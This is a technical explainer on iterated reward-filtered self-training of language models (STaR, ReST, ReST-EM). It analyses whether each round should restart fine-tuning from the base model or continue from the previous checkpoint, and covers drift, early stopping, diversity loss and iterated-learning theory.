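# Restarting from the base model in iterated reward-filtered self-training

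## The training loop and the choice of starting checkpoint

Iterated reward-filtered self-training is a method for improving a language model by training it on its own answers. It suits tasks where a program can check the answers, such as school mathematics or short pieces of code. The model generates many candidate answers, the program discards the failures, and further training on the rest (fine-tuning) makes similar answers more likely. The procedure then repeats, with the improved model generating the candidates. The method is attractive because worked solutions by human experts are scarce and expensive, while a model can produce thousands of its own.

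Once the second batch of answers is ready, it can be used to train either the model that wrote it or the base model, meaning the pretrained model as it was before the first round. The practice of returning to the base model in every round began with two early versions of the method, STaR (2022) and ReST-EM (2023). The language models they used are now several generations old, but the reasons given in the two papers are still the natural place to begin, partly because they are short.

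### One problem through the loop

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes this word problem in the prompt that guides its model: Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May; how many does she sell altogether? The correct answer is 72. The model might write four solutions. The first halves 48 to get 24, then adds 48 to get 72. The second stops at 24. The third doubles 48 instead of halving it and ends at 144. The fourth multiplies 48 by 1.5 and gets 72 in a single line. A short program compares the last number of each solution with 72 and keeps the first and fourth. After the same is done for thousands of other problems, the round ends with fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) so that each kept solution becomes more probable as a response to its question.

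The filter, which decides which samples stay in the training set, checks only the final number. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that when their trained model solved a problem in far fewer steps than the human solution, it had typically made mistakes and reached the right number by accident, though occasionally it had found a real shortcut. The filter keeps both kinds of solution, so the training set includes their phrasing, length, shortcuts and errors along with the correct answers.

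From the second round on, there are two separate choices to make, the sampler and the starting checkpoint. The sampler is the model that writes the candidate answers, and the starting checkpoint is the set of weights from which the round's fine-tuning begins. STaR and ReST-EM both sample from the latest fine-tuned model but start fine-tuning from the base model. Here, "restarting" means using the base model as the starting checkpoint, regardless of the sampler, while "continuing" means using the previous round's model.

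Restarting resets the weights to those of the base model but does not reset the training data. The round-two model generates the training set for round three, and it learned from answers by the round-one model. Earlier rounds can therefore still influence the new model, but only through the text of the samples. If the base model also generated the samples in every round, later rounds would only enlarge the first.

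### The objective behind the loop

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, the paper that introduced ReST-EM, derived the loop from expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical technique that replaces one intractable maximisation with two easier steps in alternation. Write x for a question, y for a complete solution, and p_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with weights θ writes y. The reward r(x,y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Let O be a yes-or-no variable for success, with p(O=1|x,y) proportional to the reward. The aim is to raise the log-probability of success,

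log p(O=1|x) = log Σ_y p_θ(y|x) p(O=1|x,y).

The sum runs over every possible solution text, so nobody can compute it. The way round this is to bring in an auxiliary distribution q(y|x) and apply Jensen's inequality, which yields a lower bound:

log p(O=1|x) ≥ E_q[log p(O=1|x,y)] − KL(q || p_θ).

E_q is the average over solutions from q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when the two are equal. The E-step keeps the previous model p_(t−1) fixed and chooses the q that makes the bound as high as possible:

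q_t(y|x) ∝ r(x,y) p_(t−1)(y|x).

This is the round's target distribution, the sampler's own distribution reweighted by the filter. The M-step keeps q_t fixed and chooses new weights:

θ_t = argmin_θ KL(q_t || p_θ).

Minimising that divergence amounts to maximising the average log-probability of the kept solutions, which is ordinary fine-tuning on them.

Suppose that for the problem about Natalia's clips, the sampler writes the two-step solution with probability 0.3, the one-line solution with probability 0.1, and something wrong the rest of the time. The target then gives 0.75 to the two-step solution, 0.25 to the one-line solution and nothing to the errors, which preserves the three-to-one ratio between the correct solutions. The distance from sampler to target, KL(q_t || p_(t−1)), is the negative logarithm of the pass rate, which here is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. If a sampler always succeeds,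 its target equals its own distribution, so the distance is zero.

The M-step specifies an objective but not a starting checkpoint. The previous model enters the formula only through q_t, as a source of data. Restarting from the base model and continuing from the previous model are both legitimate ways to look for the same minimum. If fine-tuning always found that minimum, the starting point might not affect the result.

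The derivation distinguishes continuing from restarting in one respect. EM guarantees that the bound never falls from round to round, provided that the new model fits q_t at least as well as p_(t−1) did. A continuing run begins at p_(t−1), so any progress on the objective is enough, whereas a restarted run begins at p_0, the base model's distribution, and must first recover the gains from earlier rounds. If it stops before then, the guarantee no longer holds.

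### Where four papers begin each round

STaR restarts from the pretrained model in every round. Algorithm 1 copies the pretrained model M and names the copy M_0. In round n, M_(n−1) attempts every problem once, always taking the most probable next token. For each problem it gets wrong, it tries again with the correct answer as a hint, which the paper calls "rationalization". If the new explanation leads to that answer, it joins the training set with the hint removed. The last line of the loop trains M, not M_(n−1), on the collected solutions and names the result M_n. Zelikman and colleagues write that they train from the original model, instead of training one model continually, "to avoid overfitting", which means learning the particulars of a training set at the expense of performance beyond it. They give this reason in the description of the method, without an experiment there that compares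 the two approaches.

In their setup, the first round had 40 fine-tuning steps, and each later round had 20% more than the one before. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they let the number grow until the thirtieth round, when a fine-tuning run took 7,912 steps. Every run started from the same pretrained model, GPT-J, but the thirtieth had about two hundred times as many steps as the first in which to move away from it, which bears on what the restart could have achieved.

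Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran similar loops on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. Each round of fine-tuning started from the model used as the first sampler, which was the base model prompted with five solved examples in some experiments and a model already fine-tuned on human solutions in others. The paper's description of the method does not explain either choice of starting point. Only the base-model runs restart in the sense used here, though the supervised runs also return to a fixed checkpoint every round. If returning to a checkpoint keeps a model close to it, the supervised runs stay close to the supervised model.

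Uesato and colleagues also varied whether old data were reused. The supervised family reused the kept solutions from all earlier rounds, so its training set grew. The base-model family discarded them, because early solutions often reached the right number through faulty steps that the researchers did not want the model to imitate. The choice of starting checkpoint does not determine whether data accumulate, since training can return to the initial weights each round and use either the solutions from all earlier rounds or only new ones.

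The main contrast is ReST, which Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied to machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. Their policy (the model that generates answers) begins as a translation model trained on human examples. It generates many candidate translations, up to 100 per sentence on the German–English set, and a learned reward model scores them. The algorithm fine-tunes the policy on the candidates that score above a threshold, then repeats this with successively higher thresholds before the policy generates a new batch. It trains one set of weights throughout and never resets them. As the threshold rises, the remaining dataset shrinks, and since "LLMs overfit to small datasets quickly", Gulcehre and colleagues fine-tuned each new policy from the previous one at a lower learning rate.

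Both groups worried about overfitting, but one restarted from the base model and the other continued training more gently. Each remark is probably only a practitioner's judgement about what seemed to work.

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST into ReST-EM by using a pass-or-fail reward and leaving out the human-written data. The PaLM 2 sampler wrote 32 solutions for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition-level questions, and they kept at most ten per problem for training so that easy problems would not crowd out hard ones. They also restarted fine-tuning from the base model in each iteration. The printed pseudocode does not show this restart. It has a single θ that the loop updates, as in ReST, so a programmer who followed it exactly would continue training from the previous iteration's checkpoint. The restart appears only in the accompanying text, where Singh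 and colleagues write that they "minimize drift from the base model" to mitigate overfitting to the task.

### An anchor, or a limit on accumulated error

That sentence joins two ideas, and STaR's half-sentence contains only one of them. To separate them takes some definitions.

Drift is the distance between the current policy and the base model, whatever caused it. One way to measure it is KL(p_t || p_0), averaged over questions. Training is meant to cause some drift, since a model that stayed at p_0 would have learned nothing.

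Fitting error is any change that fine-tuning makes to the model beyond what is needed to match the target distribution q_t, which covers only the training questions. For example, a model trained on mathematics might memorise accidental wording from a few hundred solutions or become worse at writing code. Fitting error contributes to drift, as does the filter, which is meant to move the target away from p_0.

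If restarting from the base model acts as an anchor, it keeps drift below a fixed limit however many rounds are run, and a run that continues from the latest checkpoint with the same filter would exceed that limit. The comparison with a continuing run matters because a pass-or-fail filter can also limit drift once every sample passes. A limit that appears both with and without restarts can't be attributed to restarting.

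ReST includes two methods that deliberately anchor the policy to a reference. In one variant, Gulcehre and colleagues added a loss penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the supervised policy and the current one, which pulled the current policy towards the supervised one at every training step. They lowered the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.00001 during training, so the pull was almost gone by the end. They also kept the original human translations in the training mixture to ensure that the policies "do not diverge". Both methods make the reference part of the training objective. A restart uses the base model only as a starting point, so the base model constrains the outcome only if training stops before its influence has worn off.

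The other, weaker reading is that restarting removes only the damage that leaves no trace in the kept samples. Let Δ_t be the change that round t makes to the weights. A continuing run ends at θ_0 + Δ_1 + … + Δ_t, which still includes the fitting error of every round. A restarted run ends at θ_0 + Δ_t. Its single Δ_t may well be larger, because it has to cover the whole distance from the base model in one round, but the earlier terms are gone. If round one made the model worse at French, and the samples are all about clips and flowers, round two starts with the base model's French intact. But if the round-one model has started skipping steps and the filter accepts those solutions, the next training set is full of skipped steps, and the base model learns to skip them too. Drift can therefore keep growing through the data for as long as the filter permits.

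STaR restarts from the base model every round, but Zelikman and colleagues still described a "drift" in which later explanations grew less and less like the handful of examples they had started from. Keeping those examples in the sampler's prompt seemed to reduce the drift, a remedy that changes the sampler and not the starting checkpoint. This is weak evidence that a restart is not enough to prevent drift, because they gave no measurement and compared the explanations with the examples rather than with the base model's distribution. Singh and colleagues compared the two starting checkpoints directly and reported similar scores on the trained task, with better transfer (performance on tasks outside the training set) for the restart, which is consistent with either reading.

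The starting checkpoint matters less the more closely each round's fine-tuning fits its target, q_t. An exact fit reproduces q_t from any starting checkpoint, so the base model can influence the result only through the data. A partial fit keeps some of the starting checkpoint in the result. The early papers differ in how closely they fit the target. STaR trains for more steps in later rounds, which pushes those rounds towards an exact fit. Uesato and colleagues stopped each run when the loss on held-out solutions began to rise, which happened after 70 steps in their initial supervised training. Singh and colleagues stopped when the reward on a validation set no longer improved.

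## Theory when each round is fitted exactly

If every round fitted its data exactly, a restarting run and a continuing run would end up behaving the same on the training questions. Real training does not fit exactly, but the ideal case shows how far the filter alone moves a model, and restarting does not affect that part of the drift.

### Why the starting checkpoint drops out

Take two runs with the same base model, questions and filter, one restarting every round and the other continuing. Round one is identical in both, because at that point the latest model is the base model. Now suppose that the two runs have the same output distribution after round t−1. They draw samples from the same distribution, and the filter turns it into the same target, q_t ∝ r p_(t−1). An exact fit takes both runs to q_t, and the same reasoning applies to round t+1. Each round multiplies by the reward once, so

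p_t(y|x) = p_0(y|x) r(x,y)^t / Z_t(x),

where Z_t(x) = Σ_y p_0(y|x) r(x,y)^t makes the probabilities sum to one. The base model does appear in this formula, but only because it wrote the first batch of samples. It would appear there just the same in a run that never went back to the base weights.

The argument rests on these assumptions:

- Some setting of the weights reproduces the target distribution exactly.
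- Fine-tuning finds the minimum from either starting checkpoint, which rules out early stopping.
- The kept samples are numerous enough to stand in for the target distribution.
- The samples come from the model's own probabilities, without a lowered temperature or any other adjustment.
- The reward is fixed and never negative, and on every training question the base model sometimes earns a positive one.
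- The training data determine the behaviour that someone later measures.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) analyses an older reinforcement-learning method in which each new policy imitates the previous one's actions, giving more weight to those with higher returns. For strictly positive rewards and a policy that can take any form, the exact update multiplies an action's old probability by its expected return, then divides by the average return. In a one-step task, where the model writes an answer and receives a reward, repeating this update gives the formula above. But in situations that the old policy never reaches, the new policy "can be defined arbitrarily", because its actions there don't affect the objective.

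Two training runs on word problems can agree on every problem and still differ when translating into French, where the outcome depends on the starting checkpoint and the details of the optimiser. The exact argument therefore implies equal results on the trained task but doesn't cover transfer, where Singh and colleagues found an advantage for restarting.

### A graded reward

Suppose the base model gives probability 0.9 to an output with reward 1 and probability 0.1 to an output with reward 2. The odds on the better output begin at one to nine and double every round, so after t rounds its probability is

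0.1 × 2^t / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2^t).

The better output's probability is 0.18 after one round, 0.47 after three and 0.99 after ten, whether each round restarts from the base model or continues from the previous one. Drift, measured as KL(p_t || p_0), is 0.03 after one round, 0.45 after three and 2.23 after ten. In either case it can't exceed −log 0.1, or about 2.30, because at that value the better output has all the probability and there is nothing left to filter out.

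Only the ratio between the rewards matters. With rewards of 10 and 11, the odds would grow by a tenth each round, and the model would need about seven rounds to move as far as it does here in one.

The arithmetic is the same if the reward favors the worse output. Suppose the output with reward 2 is a solution that skips a necessary step, and a flawed grader prefers it because it is shorter. The share of solutions with this mistake then rises from 10% to 47% after three rounds and 99% after ten. In a restarted run, the third round of fine-tuning starts from a model that makes the mistake 10% of the time, but 47% of the solutions in its training data contain the mistake, so a model that fits the data exactly makes it 47% of the time.

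### A pass-or-fail reward

STaR and ReST-EM use rewards of 0 and 1, so r^t = r and the formula gives the same distribution after every round. On the problem about Natalia's clips, everything the model writes after round one passes, so the filter removes nothing in round two. Drift on that problem is 0.92 after both one round and fifty.

Taken literally, this would make every round after the first pointless. Singh and colleagues came close to testing it by drawing three times the usual number of solutions per MATH problem from the base model and training for a single round. The resulting model solved 40.3% of the test problems at the first attempt, against 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. The exact theory would predict a small gap or none. The gap may partly be noise, since the researchers suspected some variance in their fine-tuning and lacked the resources to repeat the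 runs to measure it. If the extra gain is real, it comes from something that the calculation for a single question leaves out.

### What still compounds

One candidate is generalisation to problems the model could not solve before. A hard problem contributes no training data until some sample passes. If the model solves it 1% of the time, a batch of 32 samples has about a 28% chance of containing a correct solution. If training on other problems raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 81%. Once a sample passes, the problem joins the training set, where its solutions may help the model solve harder ones.

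In *RL-STaR*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) described mathematically how lessons from one question can carry over to another. Their smallest example has two questions, each with a two-step solution and two options at each step. If the base model picks the right option 60% of the time, it takes two right steps 36% of the time and two wrong steps that cancel out 16% of the time, so it reaches the right answer 52% of the time. The filter keeps both kinds of solution, so about 31% of the first training set contains faulty reasoning.

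Whether those faulty solutions persist depends on what the model is given for the second step. The main analysis makes the Markov assumption that the model is given only the result of the first step, not the original question. Most of the kept solutions that pass through a given intermediate result belong to the question for which that result is correct, so the correct continuation is more common in the training set than the compensating mistake. Under these conditions, Chang and colleagues' formula implies that the faulty share of the training set falls from 31% in the first round to 16% in the second and 4% in the third. The pass rate rises from 52% to 57%, 72% and 93% over three rounds, even though the filter is pass-or-fail throughout.

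If the model also conditions on the question, it can learn the compensating mistake as a rule for that question. Chang and colleagues showed that with an exact fit, every answer then passes after one round, so each later training set equals the first and still contains the faulty solutions. This matches the pass-or-fail result. Actual language models do condition on the question, but Chang and colleagues argued that they rely mostly on the last few steps and so come close to the restricted case.

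The theorems give the same results whether each round starts from the base model or from the previous round's model, because they assume that training exactly reproduces the step-by-step frequencies in the kept data. The pseudocode continues from the previous round's model, whereas the STaR procedure it simplifies restarts from the base model. The restricted model can't represent the full target distribution because it has no access to the question at the second step, but there is still a single best fit, which both kinds of run would find. The reward-power formula therefore requires a model that can represent the target exactly, but this isn't necessary for the final result to be independent of the starting model.

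Chang and colleagues also trained three small language models, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini, on tasks such as converting decimal numbers to binary. The models improved faster than the theory predicted. In GPT-2, the researchers traced the gap to excess probability on the steps that were already most frequent in the training data. The pass rate also rose in a case with two steps at chance level, where the theory predicts no progress. The models therefore did not fit their training data exactly, even on toy tasks with at most a few dozen possible states per step. Some of the excess probability may come from the sampling, for which the default temperature was 0.5.

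In a real model, generalisation can also make the two runs diverge. The training data do not determine how fine-tuning changes the model's answers to questions that have no solutions in the training set, so the restarted model and the continuing one may solve different new problems. They would then train on different data, and the step of the argument showing that they have the same target would no longer hold.

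The effect of sampling at low temperature compounds over rounds, even without any generalisation. Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model writes in. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and only from the 40 most probable tokens at each position.

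A question might have three correct single-token answers, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. All three pass, so the filter has no effect. At temperature 0.7 they make up about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15 of the samples. An exact fit gives the model these probabilities, and the next round sharpens them again. After three rounds they are about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.05. Each round raises the probabilities to the power 1/0.7 and rescales them to sum to one, so the combined power is about 2.9 after three rounds and 35 after ten, when the first answer has practically all the probability. In longer answers the temperature acts on one token at a time, so the calculation does not carry over directly to whole solutions, although the tendency to favour common phrasings is likely to be similar.

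So drift can grow on a question that the model already answers perfectly, and restarting does not prevent it, because the base model learns the sharpened proportions from the samples. STaR is the extreme case because it always takes the most probable token, so an exact fit puts all the probability on one solution after a single round.

### How far selection can move the model

Some filters keep a fixed share of the best samples instead of everything above a fixed mark. The standard then rises as the model improves, and selection can continue long after a pass-or-fail filter would have stopped having any effect. If the filter keeps the top fraction α of the samples, rescaling what remains multiplies its probability by 1/α. No output can gain more than that in one round, so after t rounds

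p_t(y|x) / p_0(y|x) ≤ α^(−t).

For α = 0.1 and t = 3, the bound is 1,000. The kept outputs reach this bound if no two outputs have the same reward and the cut falls exactly at the top tenth, because the third-round model then produces only the top thousandth of the base model's outputs by reward. The bound comes from comparing each round's target with its sampler, so it is the same for both starts. It allows drift to grow by up to 2.3 in every round, so it does not keep the model close to the base model.

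Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a gentler kind of selection, motivated by image services that offer several pictures for each request and let the user choose one. In their model, a user sees K samples and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reward, and the next model trains on the picks. An output's probability can grow by a factor of at most K per round, or at most 64 over three rounds with four candidates. As K grows, the exact update approaches p_(t+1) ∝ p_t e^r, so after t rounds p_t ∝ p_0 e^(tr). This is the reward-power formula with e^r in place of the reward.

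Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to maximise reward minus a penalty, which is a weight β times the KL divergence from the model it started with. Ferbach and colleagues pointed out that RLHF with β = 1/t has the same solution as t rounds of the loop. The equivalent penalty weight shrinks each round, which weakens the anchor to the base model, and by round ten the weight is a tenth of what it was in round one. If the base model gives some probability to the outputs with the highest possible reward, those outputs eventually receive all the probability, in the same proportions to one another as in the base model.

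Like the theorems in *RL-STaR*, these results do not distinguish restarting from continuing. Ferbach and colleagues define the next model as the best fit among all possible distributions, so it does not depend on the weights training starts from.

Their analysis does include an anchor in the training data. Each round can mix the users' picks with samples from a fixed reference distribution, which can be the base model. If the run starts from the reference and the picks make up less than 1/K of the mixture, the KL divergence from the reference stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. With two candidates per choice (K = 2) and two reference samples for every pick, that limit is log 2 (about 0.69). In the graded example above, if fresh samples from the base model filled half of each training set, the better output's probability would settle at 0.25 instead of approaching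 1, and the starting checkpoint would again make no difference.

Ferbach and colleagues saw the same contrast in an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They rewarded pictures that a separate classifier recognised with confidence, whatever the class. Training only on the selected pictures made the class proportions increasingly uneven. When they mixed in two real pictures for every selected one, the proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

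Reference data protect less well against a corrupted filter. In experiments on the same images, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) combined real pictures with samples that an attacker had helped to select. The real pictures pulled the output towards the real distribution, but a limited number of them were not enough to defend against the attack.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users whose tastes shift towards whatever the model shows them. Without reference data, an output with a large enough early lead ends up with all the probability, so the base model's initial distribution can decide the outcome. With enough reference data, the system converges to the same state from any initial distribution. Wei and colleagues compare their work with four earlier analyses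 of such loops by the kind of preference, the number of models and the role of real data, but not by the starting checkpoint.

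## Theory when fitting is partial or data are few

Fine-tuning usually stops before a model reproduces its training data, so the starting checkpoint has a lasting influence on the result. Restarting from the base model can therefore keep each new model closer to the base. The training data are also only a finite sample of the target distribution, which adds errors that restarting only partly removes.

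### Early stopping as a pull towards the start

Fine-tuning relies on gradient descent. The optimiser finds the small change in the weights that would lower the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. Near the best fit the loss has roughly the shape of a bowl. Take one direction through the bowl, with θ for the current position, θ* for the bottom and h for the curvature, so that the loss is ½h(θ − θ*)². If the step size is η, each step closes a fraction ηh of the remaining distance. After k steps, training has covered the fraction

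a = 1 − (1 − ηh)^k

of the way from the start to the bottom.

Now compare a run that trains to completion with a penalty of ½λ(θ − θ_start)² added to the loss. Its minimum is a weighted average of the start and the bottom, and it lies a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way along. The two procedures end in the same place when

λ = h(1 − a)/a.

For short runs this is close to 1/(ηk), so doubling the number of steps halves the penalty. For long runs the penalty shrinks exponentially. Early stopping therefore acts as a quadratic penalty on distance from the initial weights, although the training objective contains no such term. The penalty pulls towards the base model in every round of a restarted run, whereas in a continuing run it pulls towards the previous round's model, so its centre moves with the policy.

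The match holds separately for each direction. Training quickly reaches the minimum in steep directions, where the data constrain the model strongly, and barely moves the model in shallow ones. No single λ reproduces this exactly, and the loss of a real language model is not exactly quadratic. The derivation is still a reasonable guide to why short fine-tuning leaves a model near its starting point.

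### How far a restarted run can drift

A one-dimensional model illustrates what this pull does over many rounds. The base model is at 0, and θ_t is the policy's position after round t. In every round, the filter places the target a distance g beyond the sampler, and fine-tuning moves the policy a fraction a of the way from the starting checkpoint to that target.

A continuing run starts at the sampler's own position, so it gains a·g in every round and stands at t·a·g after t rounds. A restarted run has to cover the whole distance again from 0:

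θ_t = a(θ_(t−1) + g).

It settles at a·g/(1 − a). At that point the filter sets the target g further on, and training falls short of the target by g, so the value stops changing. With g = 1, the two runs compare as follows.

| Fraction covered | Start | After 3 rounds | After 10 | After 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | restart | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | continue | 1.50 | 5.00 | 25.00 | none |
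| 0.95 | restart | 2.71 | 7.62 | 17.54 | 19 |
| 0.95 | continue | 2.85 | 9.50 | 47.50 | none |

Restarting limits drift from the base model only to the extent that training underfits, leaving part of the distance to its target uncovered. When training covers half the distance, restarting keeps the policy within one unit of the base model indefinitely. When it covers 95%, the limit is 19 units, and after three rounds a restarted run is nearly indistinguishable from one that continues from the previous round's model. Most published loops run for only a few rounds, so a limit that far away would have little practical effect on them.

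The underfitting holds back intended learning as much as unwanted drift. In one dimension, training the restarted model long enough to match the continuing model's progress also gives it the same drift. With many dimensions, a restart can limit movement in some directions more than in others. In a direction that the data determine weakly, where each round covers only a tenth of the distance (a = 0.1), the restarted run never goes beyond 0.11, while the continuing run reaches 1 after ten rounds. In a direction with a = 0.95, the same restarted run can move up to 19. A restart with early stopping can thus preserve behaviour that the training data barely affect and still let the model learn the task.

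STaR gradually weakens this anchor by increasing the steps per round from 40 to about 616 by round 16, the last round of Zelikman and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. If each step closed 1% of the remaining distance (an arbitrary rate for illustration), 40 steps would cover 33% of the initial distance and 616 steps would cover 99.8%. With 40 steps in every round, the restarted run would settle at 0.49. With the growing schedule, it would reach about 8.2 by round 16, compared with 11.8 for a continuing run, and would by then be gaining almost a full unit per round. The uncovered fraction shrinks so fast that the restarted run no longer has a limit.

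Training effort probably grew more between rounds than the step counts suggest. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, rose over the first 100 steps and then stayed constant. If the rise was linear and restarted in every round, the first round was equivalent to about 8 steps at the full learning rate and the sixteenth to about 566. Zelikman and colleagues reported that slower training at the beginning improved final performance, but they did not present the schedule as a way to control drift.

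### Errors that the samples reveal

In the one-dimensional model, all drift comes from the filter. Fitting error needs separate analysis because a restart affects it differently depending on whether it appears in the samples.

Restarting from the base model erases damage that doesn't show up in the model's solutions, such as worse French after training on word problems. Skipped steps do show up in the solutions, so that error returns through the next training set.

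If every round adds one unit of error and a fifth of it shows up in the samples, then after ten rounds with an exact fit to the samples, a continuing run has 10 units of error. A restarted run has 2.8, of which 2 came back through the data and 0.8 came from the latest round of fine-tuning. If all of the error shows up in the samples, both runs have 10. Fitting the samples only partially reduces the error that a restarted run picks up from them, just as it reduces drift.

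This arithmetic favours the restart because it assumes that a round does the same damage whether it starts from the base model or from the previous round's model. But a restarted round has to move the weights further. At a = 0.95, the third restarted round moves them by 2.71 units, while three continuing rounds move them by 0.95 each, or 2.85 in total. If side effects grow in proportion to distance and always point the same way, the restart avoids only about 5% of them. If they point in random directions, three independent errors of size 0.95 typically combine to about 1.65, compared with 2.71 for the restart, so the restart does worse. The restart has a clear advantage only when the damage depends mainly on something other than distance, such as the peculiarities of one round's training set.

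Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, restarted from the original pretrained model each round to separate errors passed on through the generated text from changes that build up in the parameters. They ran ten rounds with two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each round, the latest model generated 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on them for three passes.

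Guo and colleagues tracked compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. With no filter, the score rose to 0.47 in the first three rounds and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the initial text came from an artificial grammar with no irregular forms, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. Every round began from the same weights, so the decline must have been passed on through the generated text. Keeping the best 70% of passages, as scored by a larger model on tasks such as question answering, sustained compositionality, but discarding a random 30% did not. All three filtering conditions restarted from the base model, so the comparison does not show how much worse a run that continued from the previous round's weights would have been.

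### Diversity lost to small samples

Loss of diversity from small samples is a fully revealed error. Suppose a problem has several correct solutions, all of which pass the filter. Diversity is the chance that two independent answers differ, D = 1 − Σ p_i², where p_i is the probability of solution i. The model draws n solutions, and training reproduces their frequencies exactly.

Two answers from the new model are in effect two picks, with replacement, from those n solutions. With probability 1/n both picks land on the same solution, and the answers are identical. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability D. The expected diversity after the round is therefore

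(1 − 1/n) D.

With ten draws per problem, the most that Singh and colleagues kept in ReST-EM, diversity falls by a tenth per round on average. About 73% remains after three rounds and 35% after ten. The starting checkpoint makes no difference, because the new model learns about the problem only from the sample. Once a solution drops out of the sample, the exactly fitted base model gives it no probability, even though its original weights could produce it.

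Partial fitting changes the result. As a simple approximation, let the new model's distribution be a mixture of two parts, with weight a on the sample frequencies and 1 − a on the distribution of the starting checkpoint. In a continuing run, diversity then falls by a fraction a²/n per round and eventually disappears. In a restarted run, the base model supplies some of the lost solutions again every round, and expected diversity settles at

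(1 − a²) / (1 − a²(1 − 1/n))

of its original level. With ten draws, this is 97% for a = 0.5 and 52% for a = 0.95. After fifty rounds, the continuing run retains 28% and 1% respectively. Here a restart does act as an anchor, again to the extent that training leaves the data underfitted.

The calculation leaves out the information that real loops share between problems. A solution method that disappears from one problem's sample may survive in another's, so the loss is probably slower than a tenth per round.

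### Learners that return to their prior

Cognitive scientists studied a similar chain, called iterated learning, before language models existed. One person learns a language from another's utterances, then produces the utterances from which a third person learns. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, asked where such a chain ends up.

Their learners hold a prior P(h), which gives the probability of each possible language h before any evidence. A learner who hears data d computes the posterior P(h|d), which is proportional to P(d|h)P(h), and picks a language at random with the posterior probabilities. That learner then produces data for the next learner. If all learners share the same prior, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to the prior probability of that language, whatever the first learner heard.

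The proof rests on one line of algebra. Suppose that the current speaker's language follows the prior. The data then have probability P(d) = Σ_h P(d|h)P(h), and the next learner picks h with probability

Σ_d P(h|d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d|h) P(h) = P(h).

Therefore, if one learner's language is distributed according to the prior, the next learner's is too. The chain also has to be ergodic, which requires that it can reach any language from any other and does not run in a fixed cycle. An ergodic chain has only one distribution that stays the same from learner to learner, and it approaches that distribution from every starting point.

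The amount of data per learner greatly affects how fast the chain converges, but not where it ends. In an example with two languages, the prior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and each observation points to the speaker's actual language 90% of the time. The first speaker uses the language with the lower prior. If every learner hears one observation, the favoured language has a probability of 37% after one learner, 68% after three and 77% after five. If every learner hears ten, its probability is only 0.6% after three learners, and the chain needs about 290 learners to cover half the distance to 80%. Griffiths and Kalish described this slowing more generally, noting that the chain converges more slowly when learners pass on their languages more faithfully.

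A run that restarts from the base model resembles this chain because each round creates a new learner with the same initial tendencies, and earlier rounds can influence it only through the samples. A continuing run differs from the chain because each learner starts with the tendencies its predecessor acquired.

The resemblance is limited, however. The prior in the theorem is best understood as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis, which need not match how often the base model already shows a behaviour. For example, a pretrained model might almost never answer in rhyme, yet learn to do so from a few examples. Convergence to the prior would then not mean convergence to p_0, the base model's output distribution.

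Fine-tuning also searches for a good fit instead of sampling from a posterior. Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners choose the most probable language, the outcome depends on both the prior and the amount of data each learner passes on, and the chain corresponds to a variant of expectation-maximization. The guarantee of a return to the prior does not extend to such learners.

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 a piece of data in a prompt, used its answer to generate the next piece, and repeated this twelve times in each of 100 chains. They did no fine-tuning, so every learner had the same prior. In one task, GPT-4 estimated a coin's chance of heads from the results of ten flips, and that estimate became the chance of heads for the next ten. Most of the final estimates were near 0 or 1, and Zhu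 and Griffiths interpreted this distribution as GPT-4's prior about coins.

The small-sample calculation suggests another possible explanation. A learner that had no such prior and repeated the observed proportion would also drift towards 0 or 1, because each round of ten flips removes a tenth of the variation. The end state alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Zhu and Griffiths warned that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, and that training their weights in such a chain can lead to degeneration instead of a return to the prior.

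Increasing the data each round can prevent the return, even for ideal learners. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) showed that, for any discrete class of languages, slightly and steadily lengthening the training sessions lets the chain keep transmitting what the first teacher taught. STaR's growing number of training steps is a loose parallel, since it also makes each round's transmission more faithful than the last.

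### How a filter moves the resting point

The iterated-learning theorem does not include a reward. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds one and applies the theory to language models. In the paper's model, every generation starts with a new agent that holds the original prior. The agent learns from its predecessor's data, a filter rules out hypotheses that fail the task, and the agent generates new data from the most probable remaining hypothesis.

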